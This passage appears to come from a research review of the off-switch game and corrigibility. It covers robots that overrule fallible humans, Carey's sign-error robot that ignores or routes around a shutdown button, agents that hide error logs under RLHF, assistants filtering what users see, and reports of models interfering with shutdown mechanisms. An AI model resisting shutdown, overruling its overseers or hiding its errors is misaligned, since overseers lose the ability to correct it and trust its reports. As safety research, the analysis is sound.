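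This does not yet affect the off-switch game. When Alice is perfectly reliable, asking her gives R the larger of U_a and 0, whatever the hotel is worth. Asking is therefore never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, so any sensible decision theory favours it. In the confident case, an R with r(x) = x² even has a stronger incentive to ask, about 1.0 instead of 0.5.

The objection does work if Alice can make mistakes. Suppose she is wrong 5% of the time in the confident case. The risk-avoiding R values booking immediately at 23.3 and booking only if she says yes at 21.9. But if it heard a no, it would value booking at −2.2 and would not book. It can foresee this, so it books the hotel without letting her answer. An R that maximised expected utility would not defer to this Alice either, but it would have no reason to avoid hearing her answer. Campbell-Moore and Salow assume that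 the agent cannot commit to a plan in advance. An R that could commit to booking regardless of her answer would lose nothing by listening.

The other reason an agent might refuse free information is that it distrusts its own updating. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody should be certain of updating correctly, since a stroke, for instance, could prevent it. Doubt about its future reasoning is enough to make an agent refuse, even if that reasoning has no actual fault. Suppose Alice is always right, but R thinks there is a probability δ that it will draw the opposite conclusion from her answer. If R listens and then decides for itself, listening is worth 40.5 − 41δ, so R prefers not to listen once δ exceeds 1.2%.

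If R defers, though, Alice's decision takes effect and R does not need to infer anything. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the objection about information applies when R makes the final choice after hearing her. The objection is a reason to worry about systems that merely consult people, but it is much less of a problem for a switch that works without the machine's cooperation.

### Listening without deferring

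Neth's other objection is that even an R that values information may prefer to listen to Alice and then ignore her. In the confident case with ε = 0.02, deferring is worth 39.68 and booking at once is worth 40. Listening first and then deciding is also worth exactly 40, because R books whatever she says. If she refuses, R still expects the hotel to be worth about 2.8 to her, because it thinks she has quite likely made a mistake.

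The general rule follows from comparing the two options. Deferring and acting differ only when Alice says no, so for an R that would otherwise act,

Δ = −Pr(no) × E[U_a | no]

R defers to the human only if her refusal would persuade it that the action is bad. So it leaves the switch to her exactly when it would have obeyed her without one.

Neth lists several reasons to expect misleading answers. R may mishear Alice, or she may lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. Designers could try to build an R that ignores these possibilities, but Neth doubts this would work, because a system with such a poor grasp of human psychology would do badly at many of the tasks people want it for.

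This objection is sound, and the noisy-human theorem already allows for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed a positive incentive only "provided **H** is not too irrational". Neth's calculation shows how strict that condition becomes when R is confident.

### Obedience and value over many orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked what H loses if R always obeys her. In each round of their model, H orders R to take an action, and R can then take that action or a different one. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as a hotel's price and location. H knows the weights, θ, and R has to infer them from her orders. The rounds are independent, so R's choice in one does not affect the options in the next.

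They compare a blindly obedient robot with robots that estimate θ and do what is best according to the estimate. A robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra value it produces, on average, compared with following every order. Three theorems relate the two:

1. **An optimal R never does worse than an obedient one, on average.** It acts on the mean of its updated beliefs about θ. Following every order is one of the strategies available to it, so the best strategy must be at least as good. The advantage is zero in every round only if the optimal R always does what the obedient robot would do.
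2. **An R whose estimate converges on the true θ approaches the largest possible advantage.** In the long run it does what a perfectly rational H would have ordered, and obeys the real H only when her order is the best one.
3. **The optimal R is blindly obedient if and only if H is rational.** Each order from a rational H rules out every θ under which another action would have been better. All the remaining possibilities agree with her latest order, so R follows it. Conversely, if blind obedience were optimal for an H who made mistakes, R's advantage would stay at zero, which contradicts the second theorem.

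Suppose Alice has ordered quiet hotels on nine trips and on the tenth clicks on one above a nightclub. An obedient R books it. An R that has learned her tastes and knows how often she misclicks may instead book the quiet hotel next to it on the list. The more erratic H is, the more R can eventually gain by overruling her, but the gain takes longer because her orders reveal less about θ. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations as well.

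These results are consistent with the off-switch theorem. If H is rational, R should follow her in both models. When H is fallible, Milli and colleagues let R hear her order before it decides. Neth calls this arrangement learning and then choosing, and expected-utility reasoning favours it over handing her the decision. The theorems also assume that R has a correct model, meaning that its prior includes the true θ and it knows how H's mistakes arise. Milli and colleagues found in experiments that an R unaware of some features H cares about can do worse than an obedient robot.

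### Whether less deference is a failure

On one view, an R that overrules a fallible human is behaving as it should. A self-driving car should not stop in traffic because a toddler pressed a button. Milli and colleagues give the similar example of a child who accidentally turns on a car's manual driving mode. In both cases, obeying would harm the person R is meant to serve. If R's beliefs are accurate and its goal is H's welfare, it refuses to defer only when deferring would leave her worse off on average. Neth accepts that such an R acts rationally and that its behaviour looks acceptable if its prior is reasonable.

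On the opposing view, an off switch exists to protect people when R's beliefs are unreasonable, and a small flaw in Alice's judgment can remove her protection against a much larger flaw in R's. Suppose R is sure that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, but the correct range is −40 to 60. If Alice never errs, R's overconfidence does no harm, because R still asks her. If she errs 5% of the time, R books without asking. Booking is really worth 10 on average, while asking her would have been worth 16.7.

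Neth considers this fatal to the original plan. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human values correctly, since R would let people stop it if the designers got something wrong. Once humans can err, designers have to give R a good prior over human values instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier. He borrows an example from Russell in which R has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If R is confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about people's answers, it carries out the plan without asking. A single case like this could do irreversible harm even if R deferred in almost every other case.

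The orange sky is less troubling if R recognises what could go wrong. Believing there is a small chance of disaster makes R more willing to ask, but high stakes alone do not, since multiplying every value in the hotel example by a thousand leaves the tolerated error rate unchanged. If R gives a 1% probability to a loss of 1,000 and otherwise keeps its confident beliefs, it tolerates an error rate of about 21% from Alice, instead of 1.2%. R is dangerous when it has wrongly dismissed the disaster, and no calculation based on its own beliefs will reveal that mistake.

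Less deference is therefore the correct choice for R if its beliefs are taken as given, but it is also a failure of the safety guarantee, which people wanted to hold even if those beliefs were wrong. Milli and colleagues recommend building robots that eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable. An R that maximises expected utility will not add this extra obedience itself, since it already obeys whenever it expects obedience to help. Its designers would have to build it in, and accept that R will sometimes follow an order it has good reason to think is a mistake.

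## When the robot's model of human values is wrong

So far R has mostly overruled Alice because it thought she might be mistaken. It may also overrule her because its own model of her values is wrong, and in that case R's uncertainty about them may do nothing to protect her.

### Uncertainty inside a wrong model

Suppose R judges hotels by comfort and location, and estimates that a room is worth anything from 5 to 105 to Alice, a range as wide as those in the earlier examples. But the hotel has feather bedding, Alice is allergic to feathers, and R's model doesn't include allergies. When she says no, R can only interpret this as a mistake, because every value it considers possible is positive. If R thinks she gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, whatever the hotel is worth, her refusal leaves its estimate at 55. R expects that deferring to her would reduce the value she gets by 0.55 on average,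 so it books the room.

R is certain that the hotel is good but very unsure how good, so the off-switch theorem implies that R has no positive incentive to defer.

Soares and colleagues imagined a system with the same flaw, which is unsure only about which drugs would satisfy people best. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes another, an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about which colour that is.

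Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from an online guide to AI alignment, describes the general problem. Suppose R thinks one of three utility functions is the true one. It starts to favour the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. R infers that the first function is wrong and divides its belief between the other two. It may even agree to shut down if it expects the programmers to do better than a compromise between those two. But if the true function is a fourth one, no observation can lead R to it, because evidence only moves probability among the three. The programmers may want to press the button because they think all three are wrong, and R cannot represent that reason.

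### Carey's sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an error of this kind leaves H with no good option. As in Milli and colleagues' model, H gives orders and R decides whether to follow them. R first chooses between two paths. The safe path is worth 1. The risky path is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, giving a value of either 2 or −50. H knows θ, and R knows that she orders the better action at least 99% of the time.

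If R has the right formula, it obeys H. She orders the risky path when θ is 0 and the safe path when θ is 1, and the game is worth 1.5 to her on average if we ignore her rare mistakes.

In 10% of cases, however, a programming error has reversed the sign, and R maximises 2 + 52θ without knowing that such an error is possible. It thinks the risky path is worth 2 or 54, both better than 1. If H orders the safe path, R concludes that she did so by mistake. R learns nothing about θ from the order, because the order would be a mistake for either value of θ. R therefore takes the risky path whatever H orders.

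θ is 1 in half of these faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, and H then loses 50. That costs her 2.5 in expectation. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can bring in at most 1.9, and H loses on average whatever she does. With the best possible orders, the game is worth −1.05 to her.

Carey then put a shutdown button partway along the risky path. Shutting down is worth 0 to H.

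| How shutdown works | What a faulty R does | Result for H |
|---|---|---|
| R decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Loses on average |
| R is hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | Gains 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but R can go around the button | Goes around it | Loses on average |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a sound R also does | Gains nothing |
| The same, with a matching reward; going around costs a little | Passes the button and shuts down | Gains 0.9 |
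| The same, with a matching reward; going around pays a little | Goes around it | Loses on average |

A shutdown button that R may ignore doesn't help, because R has the same reason to ignore a shutdown order as any other order. With a hard-coded button, H can order the safe path first and then order shutdown if R reaches the button. A sound R takes the safe path, which is worth 1, and a faulty R shuts down, which is worth 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. H can do better if she gives these orders only when θ is 1 and lets R take the risky path when θ is 0. The game is then worth 1.45, almost as much as with an R that is never faulty.

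This gain disappears if R can go around the button. A faulty R does not expect H to stop it on purpose, because by its own reward function she has no reason to. But it knows that she sometimes presses the button by accident. R expects a reward of 28 from the risky path, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidental shutdown would lower its expected reward by 0.028. Going around the button carries no penalty, so R avoids the button for the same reason as the coffee robot.

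Carey tried two ways of rewarding R for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes the faulty R shut down, but it does the same to the sound R, so H avoids losing 50 but gains nothing. The second reward is a simple form of utility indifference: if R shuts down, it receives the reward it would have expected from continuing past the button. The outcome then depends on small differences in R's reward. If R gets slightly less from going around the button than from passing it, H regains her 0.9. If R gets slightly more from going around, perhaps by putting the button's hardware to some other use, H loses again. Carey also considered making R exactly indifferent to shutdown wherever it might occur, but then R's choice is often undefined. Letting H settle every tie would fix that, but R would then defer to her in every state with a button, leaving little point in giving it autonomy.

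Part of this result depends on the numbers Carey chose. If q is the probability of a sign error, the game without a working button is worth 1.5 − 25.5q to H, which is positive when q is below about 5.9%. But a faulty R ignores her however small q is, because it assigns no probability to being faulty. With a hard-coded button that R cannot avoid, the game is worth 1.5 − 0.5q to H.

The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and Milli assume that R interprets H's choices correctly. A reversed sign breaks that assumption, so Carey's games do not refute the theorems. Carey argues that a wrong prior would cause the same problem and that a wrong discount rate could cause similar ones.

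### Missing and surplus features

Milli and colleagues simulated a more ordinary error than a reversed sign, in which R's list of the features that matter to H was too short or too long. H was noisily rational and in each round ordered one of 10 actions, each described by 10 features. The feature values and the weights she placed on them were random. R estimated her weights as those that made her orders so far most probable (maximum likelihood), then took the action that scored best by that estimate.

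When R's model included irrelevant features, R still did better than a robot that followed every order. In the long run it did as well as possible, because it could learn to give those features no weight. It was also more obedient than an R with the correct features. When the model was missing relevant features, R was less obedient than it should have been, and H was sometimes better off with a robot that followed every order.

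For example, suppose three hotels cost €100, €150 and €200, and R's model contains only price. The first hotel is best for Alice if she likes low prices, and the third is best if she likes high prices. No weight on price makes the second hotel the single best choice. When she orders it because it is quiet, R treats her order as a mistake and books one of the others. If R's model also includes noise, R can explain the order and will follow it. Each extra feature gives R another possible reason for an order that would otherwise look like an error. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of too many features.

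### A trial period of obedience

They also proposed a way for R to detect missing features. R first obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten rounds in their experiment. For each order, R works out what it would have done if it had estimated H's weights from that order alone. A maximum-likelihood R should nearly always agree with the order, since some weights usually make that order the best choice. If R disagrees too often, its list of features is probably too short, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimates.

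In the simulations, this R did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing. The check relies on maximum likelihood. An R that starts from a prior may have good reason to reject even a first order, so a disagreement would be weaker evidence about its list of features.

The check works best when R's model is very poor. If R knows only the prices of ten hotels, only the cheapest and the most expensive can be the best choice under its model, and R will soon find orders it cannot explain. But if R describes the ten hotels by nine features with random values, each hotel is the best under some set of weights. An R that lacks one of the ten features in the simulation therefore passes the check every time. Losing one feature in ten does limited harm on average when all ten are equally likely to matter, but in a real case the missing feature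 could be the allergy.

Carey's counterexample is simpler. H repeatedly chooses between a better action, a⁺, and a worse one, a⁻. R mistakes them for a single action, a, and whenever it decides to do a, it does a⁻. During the trial, H orders a⁺ every time. R sees her choose a every time, predicts this perfectly and passes the check on its model. From then on it does a⁻ in every round, and H's losses grow without limit. If a⁺ is shutting down, R will ignore shutdown orders permanently, even though it passed the check.

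The same thing would happen if Alice always wanted the quiet branch of a hotel chain, but R's booking system listed two branches under one name. A check can only compare orders in the terms R uses to describe them, so R's predictions may look perfect if the error is in those terms.

### Later checks and repairs

Researchers in robotics have since developed the idea that a robot should notice when its model does not fit. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot learns less from a correction if none of the goals it considers can explain the correction well. This reduced unintended learning when people's corrections were unrelated to the features in the robot's model, and did no harm when they were related. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations and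 reports two limits. If a wrong model explains people's behaviour fairly well, the robot can mistake the mismatch for slight noise. The robot also cannot tell whether it is wrong about what people value or about how they act. The first limit is a milder form of Carey's counterexample.

Language models have made it easier to add the missing features. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model compares what a person demonstrated with what the robot would have done, suggests a feature that might explain the difference and writes code to measure it. The robot then learns new weights and checks whether they explain the demonstration. If they do not, the language model suggests another feature. In simulation, this recovered features such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop. But the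 simulated check measured the remaining difference using the true features, which a real robot would not know. Peng and colleagues note that a person would ideally make this judgement. Their simulations show that a language model can supply a missing feature given a reliable signal that one is missing, but the robot in Carey's counterexample has no such signal.

Two other recent methods, from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), assume that the robot is given a complete list of features, so neither would discover a missing one. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses the observation that people who care about a feature usually handle it consistently. If a person's demonstrations pass a laptop at very different distances, the robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the distance or was concentrating on keeping a cup upright,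 so it asks her to demonstrate again with the laptop in mind. This helps with features that the robot knows about but has not learned to weigh.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) comes closest to testing the advice to include too many features rather than too few. Its robot uses a person's spoken or typed corrections to add features, remove them or broaden them (from laptops to all electronics, for example). The experiments compared it with Peng and colleagues' method, which only adds features, and with a robot that starts from an exhaustive list and removes whatever a language model considers irrelevant. Scores ran from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. When a task required both adding and removing features, the paper's robot scored 1.00, Peng and colleagues' method 0.59 and the robot with the exhaustive list 0.43. Over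 a series of corrections the simpler methods got worse, partly because they collected irrelevant features.

This qualifies Milli and colleagues' advice without refuting it. In their simulations, R could learn from a long series of orders that the extra features did not matter, while a robot with only a few demonstrations has little chance to learn this. The low scores may also reflect the language model's errors in choosing what to remove. The newer experiments measured how well the robot did its task, not whether it obeyed, so a long list of features could still make a robot more obedient while making it worse at the task.

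The editing method relies on the language model's common sense, which the method's developers report breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. This weakness matters more for oversight because those are the preferences a person is most likely to need to correct R about. The language model was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so current models may do better, but someone still has to tell even a very capable model about a preference that few people share.

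A wrong prior can also block correction even when the true goal is on R's list. In an example by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Putting the next block at the side is the only sensible move for shape A, but one of two equally sensible moves for shape B. Suppose the person wants A, but R gives it a probability of only 0.25. If she puts a block at the side, that probability rises only to 0.4, and R goes on to build B. The other move would favor B even more strongly. If R starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on B, she cannot stop it from building B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having R assume that she chose her move to communicate her goal, so the side move clearly means A. This helps people correct a robot that favors the wrong candidate, but it still gives them no way to signal that they want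 neither.

### A switch that does not depend on the model

Everitt and colleagues describe a debate, with Milli and colleagues on one side and Carey on the other, over whether it is a feature or a bug that the robot may ignore a shutdown command. It is a feature if the human has made a mistake and the robot's model is right, but a bug if the human is right and the model is wrong. The robot cannot tell from the order alone which case it is in, because in both cases its model implies that the order is a mistake.

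Carey proposes making shutdown independent of the model, so that it still works if R's prior, reward function or classification of actions is wrong. A small, simple module would watch for shutdown commands and override R. Ideally, engineers could rigorously verify the module's code. R should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, whatever errors the rest of the system contains.

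Relying on R's uncertainty would require a prior wide enough to include H's true values. Carey objects that R would then have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that the approximations needed to reason on that scale could contain errors of their own. Carey and Everitt later listed conditions under which an assistance-game R shuts down when it should. R must know H's values from its observations, know what H has seen, and be able to shut itself down, and H must not ask for shutdown when it isn't needed. An R whose model excludes H's true values cannot meet the first condition.

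Carey's game gives a rough idea of how much a working off switch can help. With a sign error in 10% of cases, a button that R can neither ignore nor avoid raises the value of the game from −1.05 to 1.45. Without the button, designers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.2% to reach the same value. Better models and checks are still worth having because they make faults rarer, but in this game a working switch helps far more.

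It is much less clear that anyone can build such a switch. Carey's games show that hard-coding is not enough if R can go around the button, so the module works only if R has no incentive to avoid it. That depends on R's goals, which Carey assumes may be wrong, and the two compensating rewards did not reliably remove the incentive. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe a suitable system within the assistance-game framework, but did not describe one.

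It is also unclear whether the module could stay small. Carey and Everitt point out that R needs knowledge of human values to judge when shutdown is needed, but not to obey, which supports Carey's idea of separating the two. But R must still understand what shutdown means. Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous if R runs an electricity network, and useless if R has handed its work to other systems that keep running.

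The experiments since 2024 described above do not settle the dispute, because they test whether robots learn better goals, and none gives people a switch that a faulty robot might resist. There seems to be no comparable test of a verified shutdown module either. The nearest evidence comes from language models that can use software tools. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites evaluations from 2026 in which some leading models interfered with an explicit shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Those models were not maximising a reward function with a known error, so the evaluations don't confirm Carey's explanation, but they do show that a designer cannot assume a capable system won't interfere with its off switch.

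## When the human and the robot know different things

Even if R has a correct model of Alice's values and Alice never makes a mistake, R may do better by not asking her. In the original off-switch game, she knows U_a, the value of the action, so nothing R has learned could change her mind. But suppose R has read the hotel's latest reviews and Alice hasn't, while only Alice knows whether her children are coming. Neither then knows U_a, and whoever decides alone lacks some of the relevant facts.

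Garber and colleagues model this situation in the partially observable off-switch game, in which each player may see only part of the state of the world:

1. Chance picks a state, using probabilities that both players know.
2. H and R each receive an observation that depends on the state.
3. R acts, waits or switches itself off, as in the original game.
4. If R waits, H lets it go ahead or switches it off.

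Both players then receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. H is rational, asking questions carries no penalty, and both players know the rules. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, the two strategies that together give the highest average payoff. Under these assumptions, only the difference in knowledge can cause problems.

### The File Deletion Game

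Alice wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. R has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0. Only R knows which it is. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Alice's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
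|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer that runs 1.0, while legacy code on 2.0 merely fails.

Suppose R always asks. If Alice has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose R runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Alice still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, but the payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest any pair of strategies can achieve. The whole improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which Alice would have refused for fear of a crash but R knew was safe to run.

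When the robot has legacy code, acting is worth 1 on average. Asking is worth −0.5, because Alice, the human, approves legacy code only on version 2.0, where it fails. The incentive to defer, Δ, is −1.5. Even a perfectly aligned robot with a rational human sometimes does better by not asking, so the original theorem depends on the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows.

### What a question tells H

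If Alice knows R's strategy, she can infer from a question that the code is modern. This doesn't change her choices in the game above, but it would if a crash had a payoff of -2 instead of -5. Code on version 1.0 would then be worth 0.5 on average, so if R always asked, Alice would always approve, and the average payoff would be 5/4. If R asked only about modern code, Alice would refuse on 1.0 because she would know that approving would cause a crash, and the average payoff would be 7/4 again.

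Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. It works only because R sometimes acts without asking. If R asked every time, the human couldn't take the question as a warning or infer anything from it about what R had seen.

R could tell Alice which code it has, though. She can then make the right choice in every case, so R can always ask her, which gives a payoff of 2. But the payoff is also 2 if Alice tells R her version and R then decides alone.

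These examples illustrate two limiting cases for which Garber and colleagues prove general results. If R's observation adds nothing to what H's observation reveals about the state, there is an optimal policy pair in which R always waits. If H's observation adds nothing to R's, there is an optimal policy pair in which R never waits. Both results hold even if neither player knows the full state. The original game is an instance of the first case. The second is more worrying for anyone who hopes to keep people in charge, because an R that has learned everything H knows no longer needs her decision.

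### More information and fewer questions

One might expect R to ask more often as H becomes better informed. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen, using a variant with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Alice's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that Alice sees only the first digit of her version number. She refuses if it is 1, because either type of code would lose value on average, and approves if it is 2. Asking is then worth 1 to R with either type of code, while acting alone is worth 2/3 with type A and 1/3 with type B, so R always asks.

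Now suppose Alice sees the whole number. She still approves on 2.0, which leaves her four possible strategies:

| Alice on 1.0 | Alice on 1.1 | R's best reply | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Asks about both types | 1/2 |
| Approves | Refuses | Asks about A, runs B | 5/6 |
| Refuses | Approves | Runs A, asks about B | 4/3 |
| Refuses | Refuses | Asks about both types | 1 |

To reach the best payoff, 4/3, R has to run type A code without asking. Alice can now judge type B code perfectly, refusing it on 1.0 and approving it on 1.1. For type A code, refusing on 1.0 and approving on 1.1 are both wrong, and she can't tell which type she is being asked about.

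A designer could still require R to ask every time. Alice would then refuse on 1.0 and approve otherwise, for a payoff of 7/6. This keeps half of the gain from her better information and gives up the other half so that she can veto any action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the one-round game to design an R that does defer.

Making R less informed can also make it ask less. In another example, R can try to fix all the bugs in Alice's code, at the risk of adding new ones. This always helps a novice. For an expert, the attempt is worth −4 if there are few bugs, −1 if there are some and 2 if there are many. If R can tell these three cases apart, it asks unless there are many bugs. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

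The payoff is more predictable. Garber and colleagues apply an earlier theorem about games with common interests, which extends Good's theorem on free information to two players. It implies that better information for either player never lowers the best achievable payoff. How often R asks is therefore a poor measure of how well R and the human work together.

Messages have similar effects. Garber and colleagues let each player send one free message from a fixed list before R moves. A longer list never lowers the best payoff, but giving R one extra message can change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Suppose R has seen one of three things, two of which are rare but high-stakes. If R can't send messages, it always waits for Alice, and she plays safe. If it has two messages, it uses them to tell her which high-stakes case she faces, and handles the common case itself. With three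 messages, it can always wait again. In the paper's own example, the two best strategies tie when R has two messages, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie. Giving H fewer messages can also make R wait less.

### When H ignores what the question means

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides from her own observation alone and infers nothing from the robot's decision to ask. They think she is more realistic because, in experiments, people who could not agree on a plan beforehand reasoned only a step or two about what the other player would do. Finding the optimal pair of policies is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

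R still skips questions with this H. The optimal strategies in the original file game, the three-version game and the bug-fixing game stay the same, because Alice's choices there don't depend on the clue. But giving this H more information can lower the payoff, so R may have a reason to keep her less informed.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which ignoring the clue leads to harm. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way if it retrieves an item. Its supervisor can't see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if it is safe and −840 if it is not, or 49 on average, so she would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot retrieves the item without asking and the stack falls.

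If the human and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it when it asks, and the harm disappears. Otherwise, she would stop it only if her own estimate of the danger were above 34%.

Part of the harm arises because the robot can only proceed or ask. In Garber and colleagues' game, it could also switch itself off. It would do so here unless it thought its supervisor might value even the hazardous retrieval very highly.

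### Whether H loses anything

An obvious objection is that these strategies are best for H by construction, because R maximises her payoff. Alice, for example, gets 7/4 instead of 1 when R runs legacy code without asking. Garber and colleagues reply that it helps to understand when an AI system would avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. They add that the payoff in the model may be only the best approximation of what H wants that a payoff function can give. Many payoff functions cannot express complex preferences, so the strategy with the highest payoff may still be bad for her.

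The file game shows how much this second reply depends on the size of the error. Always asking and asking only about modern code give different results in one case, legacy code on version 1.0. Suppose this code also deletes files Alice wanted to keep, so the case is really worth −3 instead of 3. R's strategy of asking only about modern code then yields 1/4, while always asking still yields 1. If R has a chance q of being wrong in this way, always asking is better on average only when q is above one half. If the case is really worth −30, always asking is better once q is above about 9%.

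The reply is therefore sound, but the harm comes from a wrong payoff function. The difference in knowledge only gives R a reason not to ask Alice. Asking would have saved her only by luck, because she would have refused for fear of a crash that was never going to happen.

### Whether the examples are natural

Garber and colleagues leave open whether cases like theirs arise often in the real world. But the file game doesn't depend on finely chosen numbers, since R's best strategy is the same for any loss from a crash greater than 1 if the other payoffs are fixed. Humans and AIs also commonly know different things. AI assistants already search the web and show their users only a summary, and Tong adds the example of a coding agent that finds a timing bug its non-technical supervisor could not have found.

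For the reversal to happen, H and R must know different things, and R must also have trouble explaining what it knows. In the file game, R would have no reason not to ask if it could send H the single word "legacy". The same would be true in Tong's examples if R could give a warning that the supervisor trusted. The reversal is more plausible when R's reasons are long or technical, or when H can't check them. Tong's examples are illustrations, and none of this work measures how often such cases occur.

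### Controlling what H sees

R's actions can also change what H knows. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an R that shares H's goals would ever give her less information when it could give her more with no added downside. They found three reasons why it might.

First, R may know something it cannot tell H directly. In the paper's example, H asks for a list of the available versions of a software package and will install one of them. R knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list, so its best strategy is to hide the incompatible ones.

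R may also benefit from learning what H prefers. Suppose H cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, but R doesn't know which she wants. She has to choose between two ordinary machines, and her choice will reveal only a minor preference. R can gain by making one of them look like a graphics machine, because her choice will then help R pick the right machine for her later.

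The third reason is that H makes mistakes. One of two command options is better than the other, by either 1 or 7. A full manual would tell her which is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she expects a difference of 4. If H is noisily rational with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual, because with the manual she more often picks the wrong option when the difference is only 1.

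Free communication in both directions removes the first two reasons. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because communication takes time and because people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other. In a simulation with five products, R had no reason to hide any of them when it knew nothing that H didn't. The more R knew that H didn't, the more reason it had to hide products. When H chose almost at random, R did best by making the choice for her, hiding all but one product.

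R interferes in these ways for H's benefit, since it shares her payoff. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because an H who knows R's strategy can still form accurate beliefs. If she knows that R removes incompatible packages, she even learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. But a user who doesn't know the strategy can't tell a helpful filter from a harmful one by looking at the result. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

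### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

In these games R already has H's payoff as its goal, but developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare samples of the system's behaviour, developers fit a reward function to these comparisons, and training then pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when the people giving feedback see only part of what the system did.

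In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software and a person judges its work by the log. The agent can hide error messages during the installation. If the person rarely suspects this, a failed installation with a clean log looks better to her than one with a visible error, and the agent learns to hide errors. If she is instead too suspicious of short logs, the agent learns to produce long ones that she would rather not read, just to prove that it did the work.

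Lang and colleagues compare a system that is optimal according to the feedback with one that is truly optimal, assuming that the same state always produces the same observation. They prove that if neither is optimal by the other's standard, the system trained on feedback must have at least one of these two problems. In deceptive inflation, it makes people overestimate its work more than the truly optimal system would. In overjustification, it gives up real value while reducing how much people underestimate its work.

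An R that has H's actual payoff can behave very differently. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an installation succeeds half the time, and H then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she doesn't run the experiment and gets 0. If R turns logging on, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. R therefore reveals its own errors so that H can make the right decision.

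One possible fix is to model what people believe when they give feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated people in four settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected method found it in three settings, one of them by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had been set to hide errors, so no amount of feedback could reveal how much the person minded the hiding. The method also requires knowing what people believe, but when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the result.

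Later work addresses both difficulties. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a person's belief about what the AI did as a set of features of different strengths. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs across all possible observations cover every combination of features that can occur. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affected which behaviour they preferred, so a method that considers only what people were shown will misread some of their feedback. *RLHS* (2025) has people give feedback in hindsight, after they see simulated consequences. This makes it harder for a system to gain by looking good at first, provided the simulation includes the consequences that matter.

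## Repeated interaction, costly questions and continued learning

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but a real assistant makes many, and what it learns from one answer affects what it does next. In 2025 Benavoli and colleagues still listed the repeated version as an open question.

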